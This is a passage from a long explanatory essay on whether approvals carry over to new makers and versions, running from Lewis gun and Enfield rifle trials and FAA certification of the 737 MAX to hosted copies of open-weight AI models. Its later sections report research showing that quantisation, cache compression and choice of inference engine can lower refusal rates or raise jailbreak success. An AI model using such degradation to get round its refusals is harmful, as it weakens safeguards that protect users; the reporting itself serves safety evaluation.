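The users also differed. British machine-gun schools, according to Brooks, gave most of their instruction on the Lewis, while the School of Musketry's class were beginners. About 3 per cent of the class's ammunition was faulty, or some 5,000 cartridges, which is more than one for every magazine. If the cartridges at Springfield in April 1916 had been equally bad, they could have caused all 314 stoppages. There is no evidence that they were, but a stoppage count alone cannot show whether the gun or the ammunition was at fault.

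Some of the trouble must have come from Savage's factory, because the School of Musketry found badly fitting parts before it fired a shot. The jams that began after 2,000 rounds also point to the gun, since the gunners should have been getting better by then.

The army could have run a simple, fairer test by borrowing a BSA service gun and firing it beside a Savage .303, with the same crew and the same batch of cartridges, for 15,000 rounds each, then exchanging the magazines and firing again. If the jams moved with the magazines, Savage needed better magazines. Otherwise, Savage had a larger problem with the gun itself.

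According to the Buffalo Bill Center of the West's *The Lewis Gun Goes to Europe* (2016), the gun's success in the war made the American army's rejection of it look bad. That is a fair comment on the army's public image, but using it to judge the guns the army had tested would credit Savage with a reputation that BSA had earned. In 1916 Crozier drew the narrower conclusion that British satisfaction with the Lewis "raised a presumption" that American factories ought to be able to make it well. BSA's record could support about that much, which gave the army good reason to keep testing Savage's guns but little reason to assume that the next one would pass.

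### Was the army prejudiced?

Lewis explained the bad results differently, telling the Senate committee that Crozier had used his office for "personal malice and envy". He said he had offered the army his interest in the gun for nothing in 1911 and 1912, and that the Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which considered new inventions, had turned it down outright in Wood's absence.

The written record contradicts part of this. In July 1912 the board offered the Automatic Arms Company the usual technical test as well as the field test the company wanted, and Wood signed the proceedings. Wood confirmed that Lewis had told him in conversation that he could have the gun free of charge, but the Inspector General could find only one formal offer on record. In September 1913 Automatic Arms proposed to sell 100 guns at up to $1,000 each and to charge a royalty of up to $150 on any the government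 made itself.

Crozier also pointed out that War Department boards, not he, had run the trials. Each board included only one officer from the Ordnance Department. After the Springfield trial of April 1916, Savage's president, A. E. Borie, wrote to Crozier that the investigation had been "entirely impartial". Borie wanted orders and did not yet know the board's verdict, so he had reasons to be polite. He later pressed Crozier for what he called a fair test, away from the armory.

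In October 1916 the Inspector General found no sign in the records of hostility to the gun. But he was an officer of the same War Department, and Lewis was not satisfied. The Secretary of War offered Lewis a court of inquiry, which he declined. Crozier then asked for one in 1918 and again in 1919. The Secretary assured him that he had done nothing wrong and refused to hold it. Crozier's book was partly a substitute for that hearing, which is a good reason to be careful with his choice of letters.

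Later writers have tended to take Lewis's side. American Rifleman suspects that senior officers were jealous, though it reaches this view by "reading between the lines". Osprey Publishing treats the rivalry as only part of the reason for the rejection. WeaponsMan's impression is that both men were patriotic and capable, and that neither could see any merit in the other.

Crozier's own decisions do not settle whether he was determined to keep the Lewis out of the army. In August 1916 he urged the Secretary of War not to replace the Benét-Mercié with the Lewis, and said that in an emergency he would probably buy Colts. But in the same memorandum he proposed holding back about half of a $12 million budget until November so that an improved Lewis or some other gun could compete for it. Earlier that summer he had recommended buying the 353 border guns even though he had no money for them, which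 he would hardly have done if he had been set on excluding the Lewis.

Personal dislike may well have made the Ordnance Department less patient with the gun, but it cannot have caused the magazine wear at the School of Musketry, which an infantry colonel reported. Savage's guns could have had real faults even if Crozier welcomed reports of them.

### Savage's gun passes

Savage worked on its .30-06 gun through the winter of 1916–17, and by the navy's test in April the gun worked well. Crozier does not list the more than fifteen important changes, so it is hard to tell how many dealt with the American cartridge and how many with steel or workmanship. Chinn writes that the successful gun was basically the same as the early failures except for the piston's longer free travel. This is hard to reconcile with so many important changes, or with the .30-06 gun that Savage had withdrawn a year earlier.

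The army ordered 1,300 guns on 12 April, without waiting for its own test. In May a War Department board tried the gun and was highly satisfied. The board added that the improvements since the last test "justify the delay" in recognizing the Lewis, a finding that helped the War Department defend itself. But Borie, who had no interest in excusing the department, told the senators that the 1916 test had been unsatisfactory and that the government had accepted the gun as a standard weapon only after the 1917 tests.

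The army eventually ordered 86,700 Lewis guns, nearly all for aircraft. It set aside only 2,500 for training troops on the ground, the number American Rifleman gives for the army's purchase. Lewis told the senators that the department was trying to kill his gun. Crozier answered that Pershing had asked for Lewis guns for aeroplanes and that France could supply other machine guns for the infantry.

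The board tested a different gun in May 1917, so that success does not show that Savage's .303 guns had improved. Savage had to develop the new gun and then show that it worked, rather than relying on BSA's reputation to get it through.

Even this approval did not cover later changes. In May 1918 Pershing asked about making the Lewis fire faster, and the Ordnance Department gave Savage the job. According to Chinn, Savage widened the hole that feeds gas to the piston from 0.130 to 0.190 inch. The extractor then tore through the rims of empty cartridges. The company could not fire a full magazine without a serious malfunction or a broken part, and it asked permission to give up the work.

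The department told Savage to try a hole of 0.150 inch, with a muzzle attachment to trap some of the gas. This gun fired much faster but wore out its feed pawls after a few magazines. Savage experimented with their heat treatment until they stopped breaking. One gun then fired as many as 8,000 rounds, at 800 to 850 a minute, without excessive wear.

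## How is one design kept the same across factories and versions?

The US Army could do little about the differences between BSA's and Savage's Lewis guns, since most of those guns went to other governments, but it had more control over its rifles. When the United States entered the war in April 1917, three American factories were finishing large orders of Enfield rifles for Britain: Winchester in New Haven, Connecticut, and two Remington plants, at Ilion, New York, and Eddystone, Pennsylvania. The army's arsenals together could make only about 1,500 rifles a day, so the army decided to have the three factories make Enfields for American soldiers too.

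The factories had been making the same British design for the same customer, but Crozier writes that parts interchanged very poorly between rifles from a single factory and not at all between rifles from different factories.

### Seven parts or fifty

The Ordnance Department decided to change the rifle so that it fired the American cartridge and its parts were interchangeable between factories. Crozier recalled Colonel John T. Thompson from retirement. Thompson had been working for Remington on the British rifles, and Crozier took his advice in deciding that interchangeability was worth the extra time.

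The companies' engineers first agreed to make seven parts interchangeable across the three factories and began making matching gauges and tools for them. According to Senator Chamberlain, the department then raised the number to 40 and later to more than 50, and everything stopped for a while so that the factories could make more gauges. The longer list mattered for repairs because, with only seven common parts, an armourer could replace those from a shared store but needed a spare from the right factory or a skilled fitter for anything else.

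In May 1917 each factory sent a sample rifle to Springfield Armory. GunsAmerica's *MilSurp* reports that workers had fitted most of the parts by hand, so the majority did not interchange. A second set of samples in July was better but still not good enough. The department then let each factory either start production at once and improve interchangeability as it went, or wait for standard drawings. According to American Rifleman, Remington and Eddystone waited and Winchester went ahead.

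Crozier does not name the manufacturer that started early, but he records the American force in France replying that its difficulties with spare parts "must not be complicated by the addition of any distinctions in manufacture". A later American Rifleman article, *The U.S. Model Of 1917 Rifle*, concludes that Winchester should have been more careful.

### Was the delay worth it?

Chamberlain admitted that the new rifle was better than the British one, but complained that the department was like someone who stops to choose firefighting equipment while the house is burning. Senator John Weeks added that the unmodified rifle had served England satisfactorily through three years of war.

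Weeks credited one rifle with another's record. For most of those three years, the British infantry's main rifle was the Short Magazine Lee-Enfield. The American factories made a different design, the Pattern 1914, which Britain used mostly for snipers and troops away from the front. Chamberlain also confused the two, calling the American-made rifle the Lee-Enfield.

Otterson, the Winchester manager, made a better-informed objection when he doubted that such close interchangeability was worth the wait. But even he thought the change of cartridge was well worth a delay of about thirty days. Charles Schlacks, who managed the larger factory at Eddystone, told the senators that the new model had delayed production very slightly, if at all. The factory could not have gone much faster anyway, because its suppliers had not kept pace.

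Crozier's main reply was that if the army had taken the rifles as they were, it would have had three makes in use, and a soldier in the field who broke a part could not have replaced it with the same part from another man's rifle. He conceded that the army could have armed its troops somewhat sooner by taking Enfields that Britain already had. But deliveries of the new rifle began in August 1917, and by January 1918 the shortage in the training camps was over. Crozier also insisted that no soldier had sailed late for lack of a modern rifle.

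Standardisation also made the rifles quicker to build, because a worker could take any bolt and any receiver from the pile and put them together without filing. Before the change, the most Enfields one man had assembled in a day was 50. Afterwards the record was 280 and the average about 250. Samuel Vauclain, who built the Eddystone factory, testified that one fitter had assembled 128 rifles in a day from a mixed heap of parts, and that 97 per cent of them hit the target with the first shot.

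The price also fell, from more than $40 a rifle for Britain to less than $30 for the United States. Interchangeability probably does not explain all of that saving, since the factories had gained experience on the British orders and the two governments had negotiated separate contracts. Crozier stressed that the manufacturers had defended the change against their own financial interest, because any delay postponed their profits. The delay did postpone profits, but faster assembly also saved the manufacturers wages.

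On this evidence the army was right to wait, because the delay lasted weeks and the savings in assembly and repair continued for as long as the factories made the rifle. The senators' question was still reasonable, since the case for waiting would have been much weaker if the army had needed every rifle in France that summer.

### One certificate for the design, another for the factory

In 1917 the Ordnance Department bought the rifle, controlled its design and inspected it. Modern aviation divides these jobs. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves designs and factories separately, under rules set out in *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

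Approval of a design begins with the type design, which consists of the drawings and specifications that define the product and information on the dimensions, materials and processes that give it its strength. It also includes any other data inspectors need to judge later products of the same type by comparison. A modern licensee therefore has much more than a pair of sample guns to work from, including instructions for hardening each part.

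A type certificate is aviation's form of type approval. It covers the type design, the operating limits and the regulations the FAA checked the design against. It does not show that any particular factory can build the aircraft properly.

To build copies of an approved aircraft design, a factory needs a production certificate, which depends on its quality system. The manufacturer has to make sure that workers use only current, approved design data, that suppliers' parts conform, and that measuring equipment is accurate and traceable to an accepted standard. It must keep bad parts off the aircraft and follow up any that left the factory. It also has to flight-test each aircraft, unless it exports the aircraft unassembled. A record attached to the certificate lists every model the manufacturer may build.

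The owner of a type certificate can sell it or license it to another firm, but nobody can transfer a production certificate. If BSA and Savage had been making aircraft under these rules, Savage could have obtained the rights to BSA's approved design, but it would have needed its own production certificate for its factory in Utica.

A licence also involves the regulator. The owner of the type certificate must give the licensee a written agreement acceptable to the FAA, and tell the FAA beforehand who the licensee is and how much authority it will have. The licensee must report certain failures, such as fires and engine failures caused by defects, within 24 hours of determining that they have occurred. Its quality system must also help the certificate owner deal with problems in service.

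### When does a change need a new approval?

Aircraft designs can stay in production for decades, and manufacturers keep changing them. In 1997 the FAA warned that a series of approved changes, each small compared with the previous model, could add up to an aircraft very different from the original. It adopted the present rules in *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000) to address the trend towards fewer new designs and more repeated changes to old ones.

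The rules class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Under eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, the applicant for a major change must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the applicable requirements. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate nearly the whole aircraft again, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

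Below that level, the change and the areas it affects must usually meet the requirements in force on the day of the application. An applicant may use older requirements if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant". A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Even after a significant change, older requirements can apply to areas the change does not affect, and to affected areas where the newer requirement would be impractical or add little to safety.

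Suppose a firm has a licence to build an 8,000-pound propeller aircraft with piston engines, which the FAA approved in 1985. The firm obtains a production certificate for its own factory and builds the 1985 design. It doesn't have to repeat the original design tests, but it must show that its aircraft match the design.

The firm now wants to fit turboprops, in which a gas turbine drives the propeller. It can buy engines that already have their own FAA type certificates, but those certificates do not establish that the engines suit this aircraft. The new engines alter the aircraft's weight, balance and performance, so the change is major. As a licensee, the firm does not own the aircraft's type certificate, so it has to apply for a supplemental type certificate, which combines the existing certificate with approval of the change.

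Under the FAA's guidance on these rules, *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016), the firm first identifies exactly which version of the aircraft it is changing. It then groups related changes. New engine mounts, fuel lines and cockpit instruments are grouped with the engines, but a new reading lamp is not. The firm proposes a classification for each group, and the FAA decides whether it is right.

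The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024), a mostly industry group that advises the FAA, notes that under existing guidance a switch from piston to turbine engines is a significant change, but not one extensive enough to need a new type certificate. The firm therefore has to bring the engine installation and the areas it affects, perhaps including the wing structure and the aircraft's handling, up to today's requirements. If the new engines do not affect the cabin doors, the doors can still follow the 1985 requirements. The FAA must also add the new model to the firm's production certificate.

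If the firm replaced the propellers with jets, it would usually need a new type certificate, and the whole aircraft would have to meet current requirements. The committee sees the Dornier 328, a turboprop that later had a jet version, as a possible exception because so little else changed.

### What the 737 MAX review missed

The FAA first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 it approved the 737 MAX, the fourth generation, by amending the existing type certificate. One MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).

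After the second crash, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The team published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The MAX had new engines, structural changes to carry them, new winglets and electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift). But its basic arrangement of flight computers had changed little since the original 737, and some of the requirements the plane met dated from 1967.

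The MAX also had new software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it for certain high-speed turns, then modified it to work at low speeds too, when the nose was high. In a covering letter, the team's chairman wrote that MCAS had gone from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

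MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had carried the sensor system over from the previous 737, and the new software did not alter it. In the terms of the rule, the sensor was neither part of the change nor an area affected by it. But the older aircraft did not have MCAS, so a false reading could not have set it off. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that the software had forced the aircraft's noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that they were about to stall.

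The sensor worked as well as before, but its failure could now do more harm. The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that certifiers examine the areas that a change affects and also those "affecting a change", which for MCAS would have included the sensor.

Boeing also did not consistently update its safety assessments as MCAS evolved. The description of MCAS was removed from the draft operating manual during certification, so the FAA board that judged what training pilots needed was not fully aware of the system. Boeing assumed that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would correct them immediately, but the crews on the accident flights did not respond as it had assumed.

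The FAA had delegated many of the approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. The team found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently, and it noted reports of undue pressure on some of those employees. It did not object to delegation itself, which is common around the world.

The team's findings on whether the FAA broke its own rules are more mixed than DW's report that the team said the FAA had failed to apply them. Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule on changed aircraft, but the FAA had applied a requirement about cockpit equipment to only part of the aircraft, although the official data sheet implied that it covered the whole. The process for changed aircraft worked well for separate changes, but poorly for their cumulative effects, interactions between systems and how pilots would respond.

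If the FAA had fully understood MCAS, its engineers might have spotted the danger despite the narrow rule, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to the rule and how much to poor communication. The sensor is still evidence against the rule, because an applicant could have followed the rule honestly and left the sensor out.

Official accounts also differ on what the rule was for. The team thought the rule's drafters had meant certifiers to treat the whole aircraft as affected unless somebody showed otherwise. But in 2012 the FAA had replaced the words "changed product" with "change and areas affected by the change". In *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013), the FAA explained that it had never intended applicants to re-evaluate the whole product, and that the new wording matched what certifiers had already been doing.

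### What the law changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can operate critical flight controls without a command from the crew. The act also led to a review of the rule on changed aircraft.

Since 2024, the owner of a type certificate who licenses another firm to build the product has had to meet the FAA's requirements for a safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and controlling risks. The licensee is still responsible for its own factory.

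The central tests have changed much less. As of June 2026, the rule on when a change needs a new type certificate still had its wording from 2000. As of August 2026, the rule on older requirements still referred to the change and the areas it affects. That rule was last amended in February 2024, and the amendment concerned fuel efficiency.

The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report*, dated 8 July 2026, recommends that applicants keep revising their list of affected areas as a project develops, and check that it is complete. That would address the way MCAS expanded beyond what its paperwork described, but the FAA has not yet made the recommendation a rule.

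### Three conditions for inheriting an approval

These cases suggest that a new factory or version can inherit an approval only if there is a fixed reference, a check on each maker and a rule for deciding which changes reopen the approval.

Without a fixed reference, nobody can say what a copy should match. Remington and Eddystone waited for standard drawings because the rifles already in production could not serve as a reference. When a design has a series of versions, someone must also choose which version to compare against. International regulators want to judge whether an aircraft needs a new type certificate by comparing it with a designated reference design, which need not be the version the manufacturer is now changing. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee generally opposed a separate reference, although it drafted its proposals assuming that regulators would adopt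 one. The regulators have the better argument, because if each version is compared only with the one before it, small changes can add up to a large one that no single comparison shows.

Each maker needs its own check because a good design is little evidence that a particular factory has good steel, tools or workers. The three Enfield factories had the same design, but their parts were not interchangeable. If the army had checked only one factory, it would not have known whether the other two were following the design.

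The rule about changes is the hardest to write. A simple threshold, such as a limit on added thrust, would be easy to apply, but the committee argues that it would often give the wrong answer. The Piper Cub, a light aircraft, gained more than 400 per cent in thrust over the years and was still recognisably a Piper Cub. MCAS was software, so no limit on thrust or weight would have caught it. The committee prefers to weigh several characteristics together, which makes sense but leaves manufacturers and regulators more room to disagree.

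The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further and recommended that certifiers assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise. This would make even modest improvements more expensive to certify, so some manufacturers might put off useful safety upgrades. But the applicant would also have to explain why an old part could still be trusted in its new use, which nobody had to do for the sensor on the 737 MAX.

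## Does an exact copy of an AI model behave the same on every host?

Savage began with two BSA guns to measure, but a company that wants to host an AI model can begin with the model itself if the developer publishes the weights or supplies them under contract. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, counted 29 hosts on one Chinese platform in late 2025, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Even with identical weights, those 23 hosts could have given their customers different answers. Such differences are often small, but some are large enough to matter for safety.

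### Why weights do not drift

A host can check that its copy is exact with a cryptographic hash. A common one, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one bit of one weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows how to make two different files with the same string. If the developer publishes the hash and the host gets the same string from its own copy, the host can treat the two files as identical.

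A matching hash shows that a copy of a model's weights is exact, and no gauge can show that for a gun part. Gun parts also wear with use, while a model's weights stay the same. A faulty disk or network can corrupt the file, but then the hash no longer matches. Large systems can check for this automatically. In the set-up that the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, each machine pauses to verify new weights before using them, and drops out of service if the checks keep failing.

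A hash therefore gives hosts a better fixed reference than any set of drawings. But weights need software to run them, and *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) warns that identical weights don't guarantee that users will see identical behavior, because two programs can load the same numbers and round them differently.

### What else a host chooses

Customers may not notice if a host quantises the weights, because the converted model usually keeps its name (*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, 2026).

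The host also needs an inference engine, the software that loads the weights and does the arithmetic. Two popular open-source engines are vLLM and SGLang. Each has its own default settings and shortcuts, and both change with every update.

A chat model reads a conversation as one continuous text, so the host needs a template that marks where each turn begins and ends and lists the available tools. The model is trained on one exact layout. If the template is slightly wrong, the model still answers, but it may answer worse or garble its tool requests. For Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends using only copies whose templates date from after a particular update.

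Finally, the host turns the model's output into words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the host's software picks one. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Another setting, top-p, rules out the least likely tokens. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that Moonshot AI, which develops Kimi, investigated complaints about odd test scores and traced many of them to wrong settings. Moonshot's own service now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering.

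### How rounding can change an answer

Even two hosts that agree on all of this may add the same numbers in a different order. The order would not matter if the arithmetic were exact, but chips round, so it can change the result. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 1 is 1.0078, so a chip has to round anything in between.

Suppose a model is choosing between "know" and "have" as its next word, and the host always takes the one with the higher score. "Have" scores 0.5039. The score for "know" is the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027, 1 and −0.5, which is 0.5043, so "know" should narrowly win. Two hosts add the four numbers in different orders and round after each step:

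| Step | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0016 + 0.0027 = 0.0043 | 1 + 0.0016 = 1.0016, which rounds to 1 |
| Second | 0.0043 + 1 = 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078 | 1 + 0.0027 = 1.0027, which rounds to 1 |
| Third | 1.0078 − 0.5 = 0.5078 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Chosen word | "know" | "have" |

The model chooses each word based on the ones before it, so the two answers can differ from this point on. Three of the numbers come from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), and the rest of the example is invented. Real chips usually keep extra digits while they add, which makes the errors smaller, but a large model does billions of additions for every word.

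Yuan and colleagues observed a real model making this switch. On one set-up it gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. On another it gave "know" 46.64 per cent and "have" 46.65 per cent. They ran four models on 12 set-ups, varying the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests the chips handled at once. One model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. That is fewer than three answers, because the competition has only 30 questions. On a 500-question test, the standard deviation was about 1 point. Most of the variation disappeared with 32-bit arithmetic.

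A single host can also give different answers to the same question. Hosts process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines as calling this the main reason that services' answers vary. Engineers can write software that produces identical output every time (*Stochastic CHAOS*, 2026), but it is generally slower.

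### Is the host running the right model?

Customers who reach a model over the internet can't compute a hash of the host's files. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes comparing answers instead. The tester repeatedly sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy running the published weights, then takes the answers in pairs and counts how many positions have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, a host answer should resemble a reference answer about as much as two reference answers resemble each other.

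The test adds the average similarity within each set and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. Suppose two reference answers match in 12 places on average, two host answers match in 14, and a reference answer and a host answer match in 10. The result is 12 + 14 − 20, or 6. To check whether this is chance, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random sets and repeat the calculation a thousand times. If fewer than ten shuffles give 6 or more, the host is probably serving something different.

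In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77 per cent chance of catching a model that the researchers had quantised or otherwise altered. They then tried it on 31 services from nine companies, all hosting versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the 31, or 35 per cent, differed from Meta's weights, even though the researchers accepted a match with either the full-precision or the 16-bit version. Each test cost less than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed, while all of Microsoft Azure's and Together AI's passed. (One of the three authors co-founded Together AI, as the paper discloses.)

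A failure does not show what the host changed or whether the change did harm. But one of Perplexity's services differed from the Llama model it was supposed to be running about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It audited 24 services from three resellers, and 11 failed a test that identifies models by their answers to chosen questions. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Some resellers may not have been running the advertised model at all, so these results are weak evidence about how exact copies behave, but they show that a model's name on a price list is poor evidence of what the customer will get.

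### How accurate are hosted copies?

Since 2024, developers and independent testers have moved towards publishing scores for each host. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b through a mathematics competition 32 times on each host. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that six hosts scored 93.3 per cent, Azure 80 and CompactifAI, which sells compressed models, 36.7. Azure had been using an old version of vLLM that ignored customers' requests for more reasoning. Within days, Azure updated the software without changing the weights, and its score rose to 93.3 per cent.

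Artificial Analysis (2026) now runs its own reference copy of a model from the official weights and compares each host's copy with it on tests of tool use, hard science questions and recall from long documents. In autumn 2026, the 15 hosts in Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* ranged from 78 per cent of the reference score, at Google Vertex, to 104 per cent, at Amazon Bedrock. Together AI had 81 per cent. In August 2025, Together AI had been among the leaders and Amazon well behind. The tests differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a host's old results for a model don't reliably predict its new ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, most hosts matched the reference.

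Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests companies that host Moonshot's models. Moonshot sent each host 4,000 requests that might call for a tool, then checked whether the model used one when it did on Moonshot's own service, and whether its tool calls were in a valid format. Even on Moonshot's service, the model was not always consistent about when to use a tool, so the company allowed for some variation. In November 2025, several outside hosts of one Kimi K2 version produced tool calls that were all in a valid format, while at four others only about 72 or 73 per cent were.

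Those four may not have altered the weights. The engines vLLM and SGLang scored 76 and 73 per cent in the same test, so the hosts may just have been using standard software without the step Moonshot recommends to force requests into the right format. Moonshot sells access to Kimi and benefits when rivals look bad, but it has published half of its test requests so that others can check its results. Its newer test suite also covers images, long mathematical answers and programming, and takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers.

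The inference engine alone can make a large difference to a model's results. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same and changed only the engine. One model's accuracy on school mathematics problems varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. Yet among machine-learning papers that ran models locally and released no code, only about 36 per cent named the engine. A host that wants to reproduce an evaluation may therefore not know which engine to use.

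Even developers can have trouble running their own models consistently. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse over the previous weeks. One fault sent some requests to servers configured for longer documents. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18 per cent on Amazon's Bedrock service. Another fault, on Google's chips, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

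The third fault began with a rounding problem. Some parts of the calculation ran at 16 bits and others at 32, and when they produced different most likely words, the software sometimes dropped the most likely word. Anthropic's attempt to fix this exposed a bug that sometimes made a shortcut for finding likely words return completely wrong results. The company's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

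### Do refusals change too?

None of these comparisons measured whether a host's copy refuses harmful requests as often as the original. Artificial Analysis launched a safety index in December 2026, but it compares models rather than hosts. Most of the evidence on safety comes from researchers who ran small models themselves.

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) tested identical weights on six engines with prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. For one model with 7 billion weights, the share of attacks that succeeded varied by 8.9 percentage points across engines, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks well on every engine. Durner's *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* found gaps in security test results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, sometimes of 10 points or more. Durner changed both the chip and the engine, so either could have caused the gaps.

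Quantisation can do much more damage. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and numerical format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. In nine of them, the quality of the writing stayed about the same or improved while refusals fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose by 8 points while refusals fell by 68. A host that checked only quality might well have approved that version.

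The number of bits did not predict the damage. Two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ, accounted for seven of the nine failures. With another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, refusals changed by less than 3 points in every model, according to the AI model that judged the answers. Customers therefore can't judge the damage from a host's description of a model as "4-bit". Some developers release models with many of the weights already at 4 bits, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b, and a host that keeps those weights as released has not changed the model. Larger models may be damaged less than the small ones in this study, but a host would have to test that.

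A host can also leave the weights alone and quantise the KV cache, the model's working memory of the conversation. A hash of the weights would not reveal this. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) gave models 320 harmful requests and measured the percentage they refused:

| Model | Original | 8-bit cache | 4-bit | 3-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9 | 50.6 | 49.7 | 32.8 | 16.6 |
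| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8 | 72.2 | 73.1 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 76.6 | 34.7 |

Quantising to eight bits made little difference, but quantising to two bits did severe damage. At three bits, Llama refused more requests overall but answered 12 per cent of those it had refused before quantisation, so the average can improve even as new failures appear. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also notes that quantisation can strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them.

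Batching seems to matter far less. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports 63 apparent changes between refusing and answering in tests of three small models. A person who read them found only 17 to be genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16 per cent. Across 15 models, changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards answering by 159 to 81. When Kadadekar reran 55 suspicious cases, 22 of the changes recurred on standard software and none on software that gives the same result for any batch size.

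On this evidence, a model will probably keep most of its refusals on a host that uses the original precision, template and settings, although the choice of engine can still matter. This is less certain if the host quantises the model heavily.

### What can a host prove?

Suppose a bank wants to use an open-weight model through a host and rely on the developer's safety evaluation. The bank or an auditor can confirm that the host has the right files by computing their hash on the host's machines and comparing it with the published one. A hash that the host sends to the bank proves nothing, because the host could have copied it. Even if the host has the right files, it may not be using them to answer the bank's customers.

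A reference test suite checks the service from outside. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* counts a host as matching the reference if the difference between their scores is small enough to be due to chance. A match is good evidence that the service performed normally on those tests on that day. But two different models can get the same score, and a dishonest host might recognise the test questions and send them to a better machine. Hosts also update their software, so an old result may no longer apply.

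Detecting rare failures requires large samples. If a hosted model refuses all of 300 harmful requests, the bank can be about 95 per cent confident only that it would answer fewer than 1 in 100 requests of the same kind. A service that received a million such requests could still answer thousands of them.

Some chips support remote attestation, in which protected hardware hashes the software the chip is running, and the weights if the host sets it up to do so, then signs the hashes with the chip's own key. The bank can check the signature and compare the hashes with an approved list. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that evaluated such hardware as a way to verify which model a host is running.

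The bank still has to trust the chipmaker, and somebody has to test the software on the list. Azure, for example, could have produced a genuine signed record of the old vLLM version that ignored its customers' settings. A mathematical proof that particular weights produced a particular answer would require less trust, but Gao and colleagues noted in 2024 that one method needed 41 minutes per prediction for an image-recognition model far smaller than a chatbot.

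None of these checks proves that the model is safe, since a host can reproduce a dangerous model as faithfully as a safe one. Nor do they show that the developer's evaluation covered the bank's use of the model. To find out whether the hosted model still refuses the same requests, somebody has to repeat at least some of the safety tests on the service itself, at the precision, batch size and settings that the bank's customers will get.

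## Does a fine-tuned model keep the safety of its original?

A bank that rents an exact copy of a model can at least check the files by comparing their hash with the original's. Once the bank or its supplier fine-tunes the model, the hashes no longer match, and the bank can tell from the mismatch only that something has changed.

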